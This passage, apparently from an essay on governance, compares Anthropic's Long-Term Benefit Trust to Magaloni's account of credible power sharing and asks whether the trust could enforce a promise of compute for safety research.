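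Trusts are meant to make this kind of agreement last. In *Credible power sharing and the longevity of authoritarian rule*, Beatriz Magaloni argues that a dictator's promise to share power is credible only if a party that people expect to last controls access to political positions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust partly fits this description, since it chooses most of the directors and could outlast the founders' control. But it doesn't control the research posts, salaries or chips that most employees care about. If the founders promised staff that safety research would always get a certain share of the computing power, the trust could enforce the promise only indirectly, by electing directors who would insist on it.
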